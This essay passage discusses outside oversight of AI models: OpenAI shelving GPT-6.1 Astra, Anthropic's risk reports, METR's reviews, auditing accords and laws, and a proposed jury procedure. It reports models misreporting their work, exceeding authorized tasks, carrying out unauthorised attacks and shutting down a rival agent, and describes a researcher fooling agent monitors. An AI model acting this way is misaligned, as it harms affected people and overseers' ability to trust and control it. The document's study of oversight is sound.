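At present, the company that made a model usually decides whether to trust it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

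Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved in another respect, being less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. This is the same trade-off between two kinds of mistake, since an agent can waste its user's time by stopping too readily or, if it won't stop, may use tools it isn't allowed to.

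OpenAI's decision is believable partly because it was expensive. Suppose a developer releases 98% of its sound models and, under commercial pressure, 70% of its faulty ones. A faulty model is then 15 times as likely as a sound one to be shelved, but a sound model is only 1.4 times as likely as a faulty one to be released. So the public can learn a good deal when a developer shelves a model, but very little when it releases one. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

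The bar did not keep out all troubling behaviour either. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks through software that other people would install.

A decision about release also leaves out how a company uses a model before releasing it. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for releasing models to users. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's internal use. If that is right, letting a new model work on the company's own systems is more dangerous than releasing it, and the public may not even know that the model exists.

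### What outside reviewers have concluded

Anthropic has been publishing such assessments with outside reviews since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk very low in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The August 2026 report put it at "low". Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from known faults. The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, the system being assessed.

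An AI system can pose a low risk of catastrophe and still behave in ugly ways. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news report, describes an experiment from the August assessment in which several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down one of its rivals.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld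 from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a verdict on C₁. A system that can't do much damage is safe to use whether or not it is good. The verdict goes out of date as models improve, and they are improving faster. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The same month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

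The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, though it did neither. METR has had much closer access at other times. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

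Some critics don't think METR can hold Anthropic to account. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models.

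Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. METR's ties to Anthropic didn't stop it from publishing criticism of the company in the October review, but they could have a less visible effect, such as making a reviewer slower to suspect a friend's work. An outsider could test for this by giving the same evidence to a second team with no such ties.

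### Auditors by law and by promise

More companies will soon have outside reviewers. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

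In December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may be hired a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no binding deadline for finishing.

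An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This partly answers Gyges, since a company can't cancel a legal requirement when it dislikes the result.

Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. That question is useful and has a fairly definite answer, but an auditor can answer it without forming any opinion about whether the model is good.

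### Rules for a jury

A jury judging an AI agent's conduct would need procedures that none of these bodies has in full. It would first need a specific charge, so that jurors don't convict or clear the agent on a general impression. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 are a good example of what a charge could cover. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. A jury could examine those nine runs and use the other 34 to see how often the model stayed within its limits.

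The jury should also set its threshold before it sees the evidence. Otherwise it could decide that whatever the evidence showed was good enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's assessment of biological risk. The newest model's results were somewhat higher than the last one's but not high enough to trigger the next threshold, and Anthropic didn't make clear what result would have done so.

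Advocates for both sides would guard against a one-sided investigation. A prosecutor would search for conditions that bring out bad behaviour, such as the fishing trip that exposed the model trained on poisoned recipes. A defender would look for innocent explanations, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken test. Both should be able to change the facts of a case and rerun it. The agent should not conduct its own defence, because jurors might judge its eloquence. The maker could pay for a defender, as long as the prosecutor had an equal budget and equal access.

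Jurors also need access to the full record, because whoever selects the evidence can decide the case, even if they select it honestly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four break-ins, which was found only while staff were gathering material to share with METR.

Companies have real reasons to keep some of this material private. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November work on the pace of Anthropic's research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Courts partly solve this problem by letting jurors see confidential evidence that the public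 can't. The jury could then state publicly whether its verdict depended on anything secret, as METR already does in some of its reviews.

The jurors should be independent of the maker, so that nobody's salary, shares or friendships depend on the verdict. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this, and OpenAI denies the dismissals were about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, an employee who might have to condemn the company's main product has a lot to lose. thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Independence from the maker isn't enough if the jurors all share a blind spot, because Condorcet's result requires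 their errors to be independent of one another.

Finally, the jury should review its verdict after each retraining and after any major change to the agent's instructions or tools. Otherwise, a company could keep using a verdict on an earlier version of the agent. A full trial for every update would be too expensive, so the scale of the review should depend on the stakes. For the clinic's letters, automatically running the old cases again, along with some new ones, might be enough. For the grid, a new version should start without permission and have to earn it again.

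Reviewing only public releases would leave out models that companies use internally. In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during a four-week period. A jury could do the same at regular intervals, which would make it harder for a company to avoid judgement by not releasing a model.
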